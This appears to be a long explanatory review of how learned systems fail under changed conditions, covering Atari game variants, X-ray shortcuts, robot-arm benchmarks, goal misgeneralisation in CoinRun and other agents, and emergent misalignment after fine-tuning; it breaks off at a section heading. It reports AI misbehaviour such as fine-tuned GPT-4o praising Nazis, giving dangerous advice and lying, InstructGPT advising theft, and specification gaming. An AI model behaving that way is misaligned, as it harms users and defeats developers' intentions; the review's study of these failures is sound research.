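The agents also failed on different variants. On the original Freeway, PPO, IMPALA and two other agents, C51 and M-DQN, all made between 31 and 34 crossings. With the cars stopped, C51 and M-DQN made almost none, while IMPALA did slightly better than before. In a second version with stopped cars, labelled "edge", PPO, C51 and M-DQN rose to between 34 and 40 crossings and IMPALA fell to 11. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the scores on the original game, which were practically equal. D'Amour and colleagues found the same ambiguity by retraining image networks, but here the agents also differed in their learning methods.

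### Skills the agents never had

A score of zero on a variant can mean that the agent never had the skill the variant requires. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her, and the player also gets points for punching the monkeys. Blüml and colleagues observe that trained agents prioritize killing enemies over reaching the joey. Removing the enemies took away the agents' main source of points, and they had probably never learned to reach the joey reliably. The same problem affects Seaquest, a submarine game in which shooting enemies earns points. With the enemies removed, PPO, C51 and IMPALA all scored zero.

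In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained some PPO agents on original games and others directly on variants of those games, for 10 million frames each. On seven of nine variants, the agents trained on the variant scored close to or above what agents trained on the original game scored on that original. In a version of Boxing where the player can punch with only one arm, agents trained on the ordinary game scored 1.9 and agents trained on the variant scored 82.2. Since PPO could learn the one-armed game well, the first group failed because of what its training had contained.

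Even agents trained on the other two variants, Kangaroo without enemies and Donkey Kong without barrels, scored zero on them. These games are easy for a person who knows where to go, but an agent that starts with random moves may never reach the first reward and so have nothing to learn from. Zeros in such games are poor evidence that a learned skill is fragile. Freeway, Boxing and the shifted shields are much better evidence, because the agents could play those games and the same actions still earned points.

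### Whether people are a fair comparison

People new to Freeway already know that a parked car won't run them over. They also know that red shorts don't change how a boxer fights, and that a mother would want to reach her child. An agent starts with random weights and learns only from the frames of one game. The comparison is therefore between a person who is new to the game but has decades of other experience and an agent that has never seen anything else.

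The study gave people further advantages. They read a description of the game, and the sample page in the paper also described the change ("All cars are stopped."). They always played the variant last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so some of the improvement could have come from practice alone. In one variant of Asterix, the points seem to be worth more, since the random player's score also rises, from 219 to 2,063. Part of the human improvement there, from 1,358 to 20,384, would therefore have happened with no change in skill.

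All of this weakens the claim about intelligence in the paper's title. The study can't show whether people would adapt as well without their prior knowledge. But the drop in the agents' performance doesn't depend on the human scores, because each agent is compared with its own performance on the original task. The human data only needs to show that the variants are playable and not much harder than the original, and it can do that even if the human improvement is inflated.

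Prior knowledge could also explain the losses. Nothing in 200 million frames of ordinary Freeway distinguishes "avoid cars" from "avoid things that look and move like this", but a person already knows to prefer the first. Blüml and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend building more human assumptions into agents.

They tested one such assumption, that the world consists of objects. SCoBots, the object-based agents from the Pong experiment, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 variants. Another type of agent sees only the outlines of objects. It scored 96 both before and after the player in Boxing turned red, while ordinary PPO fell from 99 to −1. Not seeing colours protects this agent from colour changes, but it can still misjudge how things move. When the cars in Freeway were stopped, it made no crossings.

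IMPALA's average score over all the variants was still above that of human experts. However, the expert scores come from the original games, and people generally do better on the variants, so this standard is probably too low. The ordinary participants played both versions, and IMPALA outscored them on 12 of the 15 originals but on only 5 of the variants, although its scores were close to theirs on three of the other ten.

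No later result seems to overturn these findings. *JAXtari* (2026), which presents a faster and more easily modified version of the Atari games, still describes failure under small shifts as a central challenge for the field.

### Hospitals and textures

The best-known early cases come from image recognition. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. They trained networks to recognise signs of pneumonia, then compared the networks' performance on new X-rays from the same institutions with their performance on X-rays from elsewhere.

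A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without it.

Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the National Institutes of Health images. Guessing by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. Networks could identify an X-ray's hospital more than 99.9% of the time, so this cue was available to them. When the researchers resampled the training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network performed about as well in Indiana as on images from the hospitals it had trained on. This is stronger evidence than the drop alone because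 it ties the loss to a particular cue.

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while the image network ResNet-50 chose it only 22% of the time. Texture is a good cue in ordinary photographs, but outline drawings lack it, and networks like ResNet-50 do badly on them. A 2020 review by Geirhos and colleagues gathered many such cases under the name "shortcut learning".

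Larger networks with broader training come much closer to human behaviour on this test. By 2023, a Google network with 22 billion adjustable numbers, trained on about four billion images, classified images by shape 87% of the time. The gain fits the improvement that D'Amour and colleagues saw between ResNet-50 and the much larger Big Transfer. I don't expect size to help as much with the X-rays, because the hospital predicted the right answer in training, as the ink marks did for skin lesions.

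### Robot arms and moved cameras

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a bottle of salad dressing and putting it in a basket. Many models succeed more than 95% of the time.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. They tested three well-known models after larger changes. When they moved an object by more than 0.2 simulator units, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, because the arm reached for the object's original position. π0.5, a larger model with more varied training, sometimes succeeded with shifts of up to about 0.4 units. On one task set,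 it succeeded 38% of the time after position changes, compared with zero for the other two models.

In other trials, the arm repeated the motions of the original task even though the task had changed. It closed on nothing when the researchers removed the salad dressing, and it followed nearly the same path when they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd". These trials are illustrations, not measured success rates, but they make it unlikely that the models were locating the bottle.

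In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. One of the best, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded on 97.1% of the standard tasks. Its success fell to 92.4% with new background textures, 81.5% with reworded instructions and 77.1% with a new layout of objects. It fell much further when they moved the camera (59.7%) or started the robot arm in a different pose (37.2%). π0's success fell from 94.2% on the standard tasks to 15.8% with a moved camera and 6.6% with a new starting pose.

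The researchers call these changes modest, but only some of them are. In some trials they turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, but in others they moved it up to twice as far away or swung it far around the scene. A person steering the arm through that camera might also need a moment to adjust, but would be unlikely to drop from 94% to 16%.

A second camera on the arm's wrist helps when the main camera is moved. OpenVLA-OFT normally has one, and a version without it dropped to a 16.8% success rate when the main camera moved. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its view of an object during a grasp stays much the same wherever the main camera is.

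The fairly good score with reworded instructions was misleading, because a model that ignores its instructions will look robust to rewording. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one set of tasks hardly changed. When they asked models for a different object in the same scene, the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. The arm's skill was intact, but it usually reached for the original object.

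The layout score also combines two changes that had different effects. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene made little difference to several of the models, but moving the target greatly reduced their performance, as Zhou and colleagues also found. When Fei and colleagues applied two kinds of change at once, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than would be expected if the two effects were independent. Testing one change at a time therefore overestimates how well a model would work in a real building, where the lighting, camera and clutter can all differ at once.

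### Improvement in 2026

Newer models do much better on the same test. Fei and colleagues' best reported result for a model not trained on their variations was 69.6% over all 10,030 altered tasks. Several models from 2026 exceed 85% without such training, including *StellaVLA* (2026) at 85.1% and *ZimaBlue* (2026) at 86.7%. *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports 89.6%.

*ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 98.2% on the standard tasks and 87.8% on the altered ones, so its model still fails nearly seven times as often after the changes. With a moved camera, it succeeds 60.9% of the time. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model called ABot-M0, which scores 96.75% on the standard tasks and does worst after changes to the arm's pose and the camera. By contrast, the model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) copes comparatively well with a moved camera but badly with new lighting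 and backgrounds, which have little effect on most of the other models.

| Success on altered tasks (%) | All changes | Camera | Arm pose | Lighting | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 (Fei and colleagues) | 53.6 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fei and colleagues) | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| Leap-VLA | 69.2 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| ABot-M0 (RoboSeed) | 80.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
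| iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni | 89.6 | 84.8 | 85.5 | 98.4 | 94.3 |

(The scores for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT differ slightly from those above because Fei and colleagues filtered and rebalanced the tasks for the final test.)

These figures probably overstate the models' skill somewhat. Developers mostly report their own scores, and the test has been public since October 2025, so they can adjust their designs to raise the score without training on the altered tasks. *MemoryVLA++* (2026), for example, evaluates its model on the altered tasks every 10,000 training steps and reports the best result. All of the trials also take place in simulation. Even so, a rise of 20 points in about a year is too large to dismiss.

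Training on the variations can help even more. After such training, *ZimaBlue*'s score with a moved camera rose from 58.1% to 95.4%. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) starts with a model that had seen only one camera position, which scored 91.1% from that position and 16.8% from others. Training on pictures from many positions raised the score from other positions to 74.7% but lowered the score from the original position to 78.7%. The researchers then rendered the same moments from different viewpoints and trained the model to act consistently across them, which gave 87.2% from other positions and 94.2% from the original one.

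Once a model has trained on moved cameras, a moved camera is no longer out of distribution. A high score then shows that the model has learned to handle moved cameras, but it may still fail under a change that was missing from its training. Varied training also helps with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new arm pose.

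### Training methods or learning itself

Nobody trained the systems in these experiments to handle variation, which limits what the results show. An agent that has only seen moving cars, for example, has had no training with parked ones. The experiments support a claim about a common way of building learned systems, in which developers train a system on a narrow set of conditions until it succeeds there. Skill acquired this way often depends on details of those conditions that seem irrelevant to people, and it can vanish when the details change.

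These results don't support the claim that learning itself makes systems fragile. The same PPO method that failed at one-armed boxing learned it when trained on it, and robot models improved by 20 points with better designs and broader training. People also learn, and they coped with nearly all of the altered games.

More variety in training doesn't completely solve the problem, because developers can't vary a condition they haven't thought of. Go programs that have played millions of games against themselves still lose to odd strategies that a human amateur can carry out, and language models, whose training is even broader, also behave unexpectedly.

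A learned system's success in training doesn't show how much of its skill will remain when the task is altered. Researchers have to measure this separately for each system and each kind of change.

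## Retained skill turned to the wrong goal

When the robot arm reached for the alphabet soup instead of the tomato sauce named in its instructions, it had kept its skill but applied it to the wrong object. Researchers use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for failures in which a system trained with a correct reward keeps its skill in new conditions but acts as if pursuing an unintended goal. The standard example comes from a simple video game.

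### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the platform game CoinRun to test how well agents play levels they haven't seen. A character starts at the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, and agents that train on enough of them play new ones almost perfectly.

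In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels, then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, though they sometimes collected it by running into it. Later papers usually cite the team's 2022 revision, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues.

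Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that always moved right and jumped at random. The trained agent's advantage could come entirely from dodging obstacles better. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it.

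The 41% of levels in which the agent didn't get the coin include some where it died or got stuck, so the figure isn't a pure rate of goal misgeneralisation. The figure also leaves out levels in which the agent ignored the coin but hit it anyway. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ considerably from those of the original experiment, which used a different baseline.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found clearer evidence that the agent wasn't aiming for the coin. (This is a different group from the Shah and colleagues who studied simplicity bias.) When they made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as before. An agent that steered towards coins would have done worse.

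Varying the coin's position in training greatly reduces the problem. Koch and colleagues trained more agents, placing the coin at random 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The more often they moved it, the less often the agents ran past it to the end of the level. Moving it 2% of the time cut this failure to roughly a third, although the agents died or got stuck more often. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

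A few exceptions won't always be enough, as the photographs of blond men showed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a different remedy, training agents to minimise the largest gap between the reward they earn and the best achievable reward.

### Keys and chests

In CoinRun, reaching the end of the level and reaching the coin are the same thing throughout training. A second experiment by Koch and colleagues shows that the two goals don't have to match this closely. An agent moves through a maze with keys and locked chests, and picks up any key it touches. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, but picking up a key earns nothing by itself.

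The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Keys were scarce, so an agent that collected every key and opened chests along the way did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

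The researchers suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because an agent picks up keys more often than it receives rewards. More generally, they list three conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce a robust skill, some unintended goal must roughly match the reward during training, and that goal must stop matching the reward afterwards. CoinRun meets all three because its obstacles vary from level to level while the coin's position doesn't.

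The agent could still learn the intended goal under these conditions. Which goal it learns depends on the same training tendencies that determine which cues an image recognition system uses.

### Two definitions

The definition used by Koch and colleagues starts with a reward R and an agent trained to maximise it. If the agent then gets low reward out of distribution because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different" reward R′, it has misgeneralised its goal. Armstrong and colleagues put this in symbols. Write π for the agent's policy, and π^R and π^R′ for policies that maximise R and R′. Then

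in training: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

in the new conditions: π ≈ π^R′, but π is not close to π^R.

In CoinRun, R is a reward for getting the coin and R′ is a reward for reaching the right-hand end.

"Appears to optimise" needs a further test, because any behaviour, however random, maximises some reward. One could simply invent a reward for doing exactly what the agent did. The 2022 version therefore borrows a method from Orseau and colleagues that compares two explanations of the path τ an agent took. One explanation is that the agent was heading for some goal, with occasional random steps. The other is that it was a "device", which follows a fixed table from what it sees to what it does. If p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ) are the probabilities of the path under each explanation, and the two start out equally likely, then

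p(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

The researchers tested the formula on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that went straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved scored 0.9999. Paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised route scored 0.07. The formula separates the two failures in clear cases, but the researchers had constructed the paths to fit the categories. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments and that it is hard to say which goals to include.

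Shah and colleagues define the failure without mentioning reward, in terms of two properties:

- A system is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little further training or prompting would make it do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch.
- Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well, with no further adjustment.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system can perform the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal and not the intended one.

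This definition is broader because it covers systems that don't learn from reward, but narrower because it requires the system to be capable of the intended task. Suppose someone moves the coin to a ledge that takes a difficult jump to reach, one never required in training, and the agent runs past it to the end. Shah and colleagues would count this as a capability failure if the agent couldn't quickly learn the jump. Koch and colleagues' definition has no such condition, so the agent's skilful run to the wrong place could meet it.

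The ordinary CoinRun agent probably meets the stricter definition. After a person picked which of two pictures showed the goal, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent for 100,000 further steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels and turned back for coins that the standard agent ignored. The method is proprietary to the researchers' own company, which is a reason for some caution about the result.

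*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that neither definition formally specifies how low the reward must be. In CoinRun, a result of 59% is only slightly above the 55.50% from running right at random, though it looks respectable on its own.

Because Shah and colleagues' definition is so general, it applies even to a program with three adjustable numbers. In their example, an assistant learns to book flights by finding weights that explain a customer's past choices. It scores each flight as

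score = a · price + b · stops + c · night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and books the flight with the highest score. Alice, the customer, dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. She once chose a non-stop night flight at price 7 over a one-stop night flight at price 4 and a one-stop day flight at price 8. Her weights give these flights −10, −12 and −13. The weights 1, −5 and 2 give them 9, 1 and 3, so they also explain her choice, and they explain her other recorded choice as well. But an assistant with these weights acts as if Alice liked expensive night flights. If it had to choose between two non-stop flights, one by day at price 4 and one by night at price 9, it would book the second.

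### An agent that followed its partner

The same agent can lose its skill under one change and keep it under another. Shah and colleagues show this with an agent that other researchers had built to study how agents learn from each other. It moves through a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres, and has to visit the spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It doesn't know the order at the start, but gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one.

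In training, the agent often had a partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the correct order but could disappear partway through a game. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order afterwards, which was much quicker than finding the order by trial and error. The agent received no reward for following, but part of its training required it to predict where the partner was, which may have made following easier to learn.

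The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following it and losing reward, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its observations included the reward it had just received, so it had the information to detect the problem. The intended behaviour was to follow the partner at first, notice the penalties and then look for the right order alone.

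In another test, the partner was normal but the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

Both changes made the agent fail at its task, but the score alone doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. To tell them apart, we can check whether a different task accurately describes the agent's behaviour. With the anti-expert, the agent steered around obstacles and kept up with its partner, so "follow the partner" describes its behaviour accurately and predicts where it will go next. With the flipped view, no such description fits, so this was a capability failure.

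CoinRun allows the same comparison. When Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the image the agent saw, the agent lost its skill. Whether an agent misgeneralises its goal therefore depends on the change in conditions as well as on the agent.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the distinction between the two failures as a sensible way to describe behaviour, but argues that one remedy can reduce both. The paper studies agents that set their own targets and then try to reach them. An agent that gets better at recognising targets it can't reach acts more competently and is less likely to pursue bad targets.

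### Distinguishing a wrong goal from a wrong reward

An agent can also pursue an unwanted goal because its makers rewarded the wrong thing. If CoinRun had rewarded agents for moving right, running past the coin would have been what they were trained to do. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward misspecification.

The agent's score usually distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a badly written reward. An agent with a badly written reward behaves in an unwanted way and still scores highly, while an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly on its own training reward once conditions change. The CoinRun agent gets nothing for reaching the end without the coin, and the sphere agent receives penalties. Their rewards were correct but didn't distinguish the intended goal from another one in the situations met in training.

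*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that developers may specify a goal imperfectly, and the system may then also generalise it in an undesirable way.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a model learned the wrong goal despite correct feedback or was rewarded for the bad behaviour during training. InstructGPT, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, learned from people's comparisons of its answers and was supposed to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. This looks like goal misgeneralisation, as if the model had learned to be informative even when that does harm. But raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have rewarded this answer.

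*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a follow-up post by Shah's group, proposes asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the case is goal misgeneralisation, and if not, it is specification gaming. The researchers asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that some raters would have liked the harmful answer and others wouldn't. The researchers expect such questions to become harder to settle as systems and their training grow more complicated.

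### A language model that asked one question too many

Language models can learn a task from examples in their prompt, without any change to their parameters. Shah and colleagues used this ability to look for goal misgeneralisation in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt described a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 and asks the user for any values it doesn't know. It also included ten sample conversations, in which every expression had exactly two unknown variables.

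The researchers then gave Gopher expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. With one or three unknowns, it generally asked for the missing values and then answered. With none, it asked a pointless question. When the user asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user replied with 6.

The researchers describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. All ten examples fit both this goal and the intended one, which was to ask only for missing information. The prompt's written description fit only the intended goal, since it said that the system gives the value once all the variables are known. Gopher apparently followed the pattern of the examples instead.

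The evidence for retained skill is weaker here than in the games. Gopher could evidently add 6 and 2, but it made arithmetic mistakes in some other conversations. A reader of the follow-up post thought it awkward to speak of a language model's goals and called the behaviour faulty pattern-matching. The two descriptions are compatible, since Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour fit some other task and don't claim that Gopher wanted to ask questions.

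### When retained skill makes an error costlier

In the sphere game, an agent that gets stuck or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, because it reaches few spheres and some of those may be correct. The agent that follows the anti-expert navigates well enough to reach many spheres, but it takes them in the wrong order, so its score falls far below zero.

Greater skill also led to worse results in an experiment with trees. An agent on a small grid earned a reward for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. The agent kept learning as it acted, with no separate test. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid usually had all of its ten trees. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all of them and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version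 where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent never recovered.

A reader of the follow-up post reasonably saw the first version as a success because the agent learned from its mistake. But the second version shows that an agent may learn from a mistake too late.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a more general argument about agents that plan with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that judges how good the result would be. Better predictions normally make such an agent more competent and reliable. But if its judgements are wrong, better predictions can do harm by helping it reach the wrong results more effectively.

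How bad an accident can be depends on what the system controls. A controller that breaks down in a chemical plant could do far more harm than an agent that competently collects too many keys. Koch and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they argue that incompetence can only cause accidents, such as a self-driving car failing to brake, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can do arbitrarily badly.

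Retained skill can also make an error less harmful when the wrong goal largely overlaps with the intended one. Gopher's unintended goal makes the user give one unnecessary reply, but Gopher still answers 6 + 2 correctly. A model that had lost its skill might have given a wrong answer. The CoinRun agent still gets more than half of the moved coins by running to the right, while an agent that got stuck at the start would get almost none. Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal does the most damage when that goal conflicts with the intended one, as it does with the anti-expert.

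### Whether there is one correct generalisation

Some researchers object to the word "misgeneralisation" because it suggests that there is one correct way to extend the training data and the system missed it. In CoinRun, the training data fits "get the coin" and "reach the end" equally. On this view, the agent generalised well, but in a way the developers didn't want.

Another experiment by Koch and colleagues supports the objection. They trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it almost always went to the yellow star. Nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice was a mistake in itself. The researchers say only that the star would be the wrong choice if someone had wanted the agent to collect gems.

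Defenders of the term reply that programmers call software wrong when it doesn't do what they meant it to do. In the same way, "misgeneralisation" can mean generalising in a way the developers didn't intend. This use is reasonable, but it requires a clear intention. The intention is clear in CoinRun, where the reward was for the coin, but not in the gem experiment until someone says what the agent was for. One proposed alternative, "malgeneralisation", doesn't imply that there is a correct answer, but readers could mistake it for a claim about malice.

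A related complaint is that the term covers different things. A system might have learned one clear but wrong goal, or it might have several tendencies that happened to balance in training and no longer do. Shah and colleagues give an example of the second case. Their agent earned reward by collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroy monsters. It trained in 25-step games, where monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. But it collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. "Collect apples and shields" describes this behaviour, though less neatly than "reach the end" describes the CoinRun agent's behaviour.

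### Whether the goal is in the agent or in the description

Both definitions rely on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as having one helps to predict its behaviour. Neither requires a goal to exist inside the system. One objection is that observers can then read goals into almost anything.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the pneumonia network that relied on hospitals could be said to have the goal of detecting the hospital, and that a program that tells wolves from huskies by the snow has the goal of detecting snow. Calling this a "goal" adds little to saying that an image classifier learned a shortcut. The word is more useful for agents that act over many steps, because knowing their goal lets us predict what they will do when an obstacle is in the way or a partner changes direction.

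Even there, the obvious description can be wrong. Koch and colleagues trained two parts of the agent together, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic predicted much more reward near the wall at the end of a level than elsewhere, with no noticeable difference whether or not a coin was visible. This suggested that the goal was to reach the wall. The researchers then made the wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept moving right, away from where its critic predicted the most reward. "Move right" therefore describes the actor better than "reach the wall", though the two look the same in ordinary levels.

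The experiment partly answers the objection. A goal inferred from behaviour is a hypothesis, and researchers can test it by finding a situation in which two descriptions of the goal predict different actions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* instead defines goals by what a policy represents internally. That definition would support stronger claims about an agent, but researchers would have to look inside the network to check them. The behaviour described here doesn't settle whether agents like these are truly goal-directed.

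### How common the failure is

Researchers deliberately produced most of these examples. Koch and colleagues moved the coin to cause the failure, and Shah and colleagues write that many of their examples were designed to show it and so are little evidence of how often it occurs.

In a comment under *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah recalled from memory how much adjustment the examples needed. The sphere agent and InstructGPT misgeneralized without any, and the Gopher example worked immediately. The game with monsters took considerable adjustment. At first the agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. In another version it moved almost at random, apparently because it hadn't learned to plan a route.

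Other attempts never worked well enough to publish. The group suspected that a language model that had summarised news articles might learn to state facts about the world for their own sake, and then invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. The model did sometimes invent facts, but Shah recalled that its behaviour was generally strange and didn't look like competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

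A commenter concluded that systems in unusual situations can misgeneralise while staying surprisingly competent, but that this doesn't happen by default. Shah agreed about the systems of that time but not about future ones, because he expected them to become more general and more competent.

His argument has some force, since a system can only misuse a skill it has kept, and newer robot models keep much more of their skill when conditions change. If skills become robust faster than goals do, more of the remaining failures will involve skilful pursuit of the wrong goal. But the broader training that makes skills robust can also separate the intended goal from the unintended one, as moving the coins did. The designed examples can't show which effect is stronger, because that requires testing many agents on cases that weren't chosen for their failures. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential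 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins this work with more than 100 training procedures and over 250 unfamiliar environments.

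## Language models: narrow training with wide effects

Language models get the broadest training of any learned systems. They first learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which for the largest models covers much of the written record. Training this varied should separate many cues that occur together in a narrow data set. Yet researchers have found that further training on a few thousand examples of one narrow task can change how a model answers unrelated questions.

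### What is unfamiliar to a language model

A chatbot is trained on several distributions in turn. Developers first train it to predict the next word in text, then train it on sample conversations, then reward it for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. A customer may fine-tune it again for a particular job. A question about grouting tiles could resemble thousands of examples from the first stage, a handful from the second and none from the last, so whether it is out of distribution depends on the stage.

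The same fine-tuning data can also have different effects depending on the model's earlier training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one task can widen the range of contexts in which a later round of fine-tuning changes its behaviour.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by defining OOD relative to the last stage of training alone. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a subject is out of distribution if the fine-tuning data doesn't represent it. Advice about home repairs is therefore OOD for a model fine-tuned on medical questions, even if its earlier training included a lot of text about home repairs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sorted its test questions into 15 subjects and dropped those that matched the fine-tuning data. For instance, a request for malicious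 software is not OOD for a model fine-tuned on insecure code.

The subjects of two prompts can be a poor guide to how similarly a model treats them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that bad behaviour learned in fine-tuning spread easily to new subjects when the kind of task stayed the same, but much less to new kinds of task, even on similar subjects.

Unusual wording is the best-known change from training conditions for language models. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the numbers in school arithmetic problems and found that language models solved fewer of them. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by as much as 65%. Those models are now several generations old, so the finding doesn't show that current models have the same weakness.

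Other shifts come from how people use a model. A model trained mostly on short exchanges may have to work through a problem with hundreds of steps. One trained mainly on conversation may be given tools, such as the ability to run programs, and one trained on simulated computers may later operate real ones. Situations like these can fall outside a model's training even when it can interpret every word it receives.

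### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and their answers. Every answer contained code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly.

In some replies, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts. Another language model gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well it fitted human values and one for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for values and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the answers were misaligned by this measure. The rate rose to 65% when the researchers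 made the questions look more like programming tasks.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from the same requests answered with secure code, and it showed no broad change. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the requests openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. This model also gave normal answers to the unrelated questions. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect. It also mattered whether the flaws appeared to be help the user had requested or harm hidden from the user.

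The effect doesn't depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the original result, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in each field made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice in the same fields did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

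Training on bad advice can also have a larger effect than training on bad code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of out-of-domain prompts, respectively.

### Harmless data with odd results

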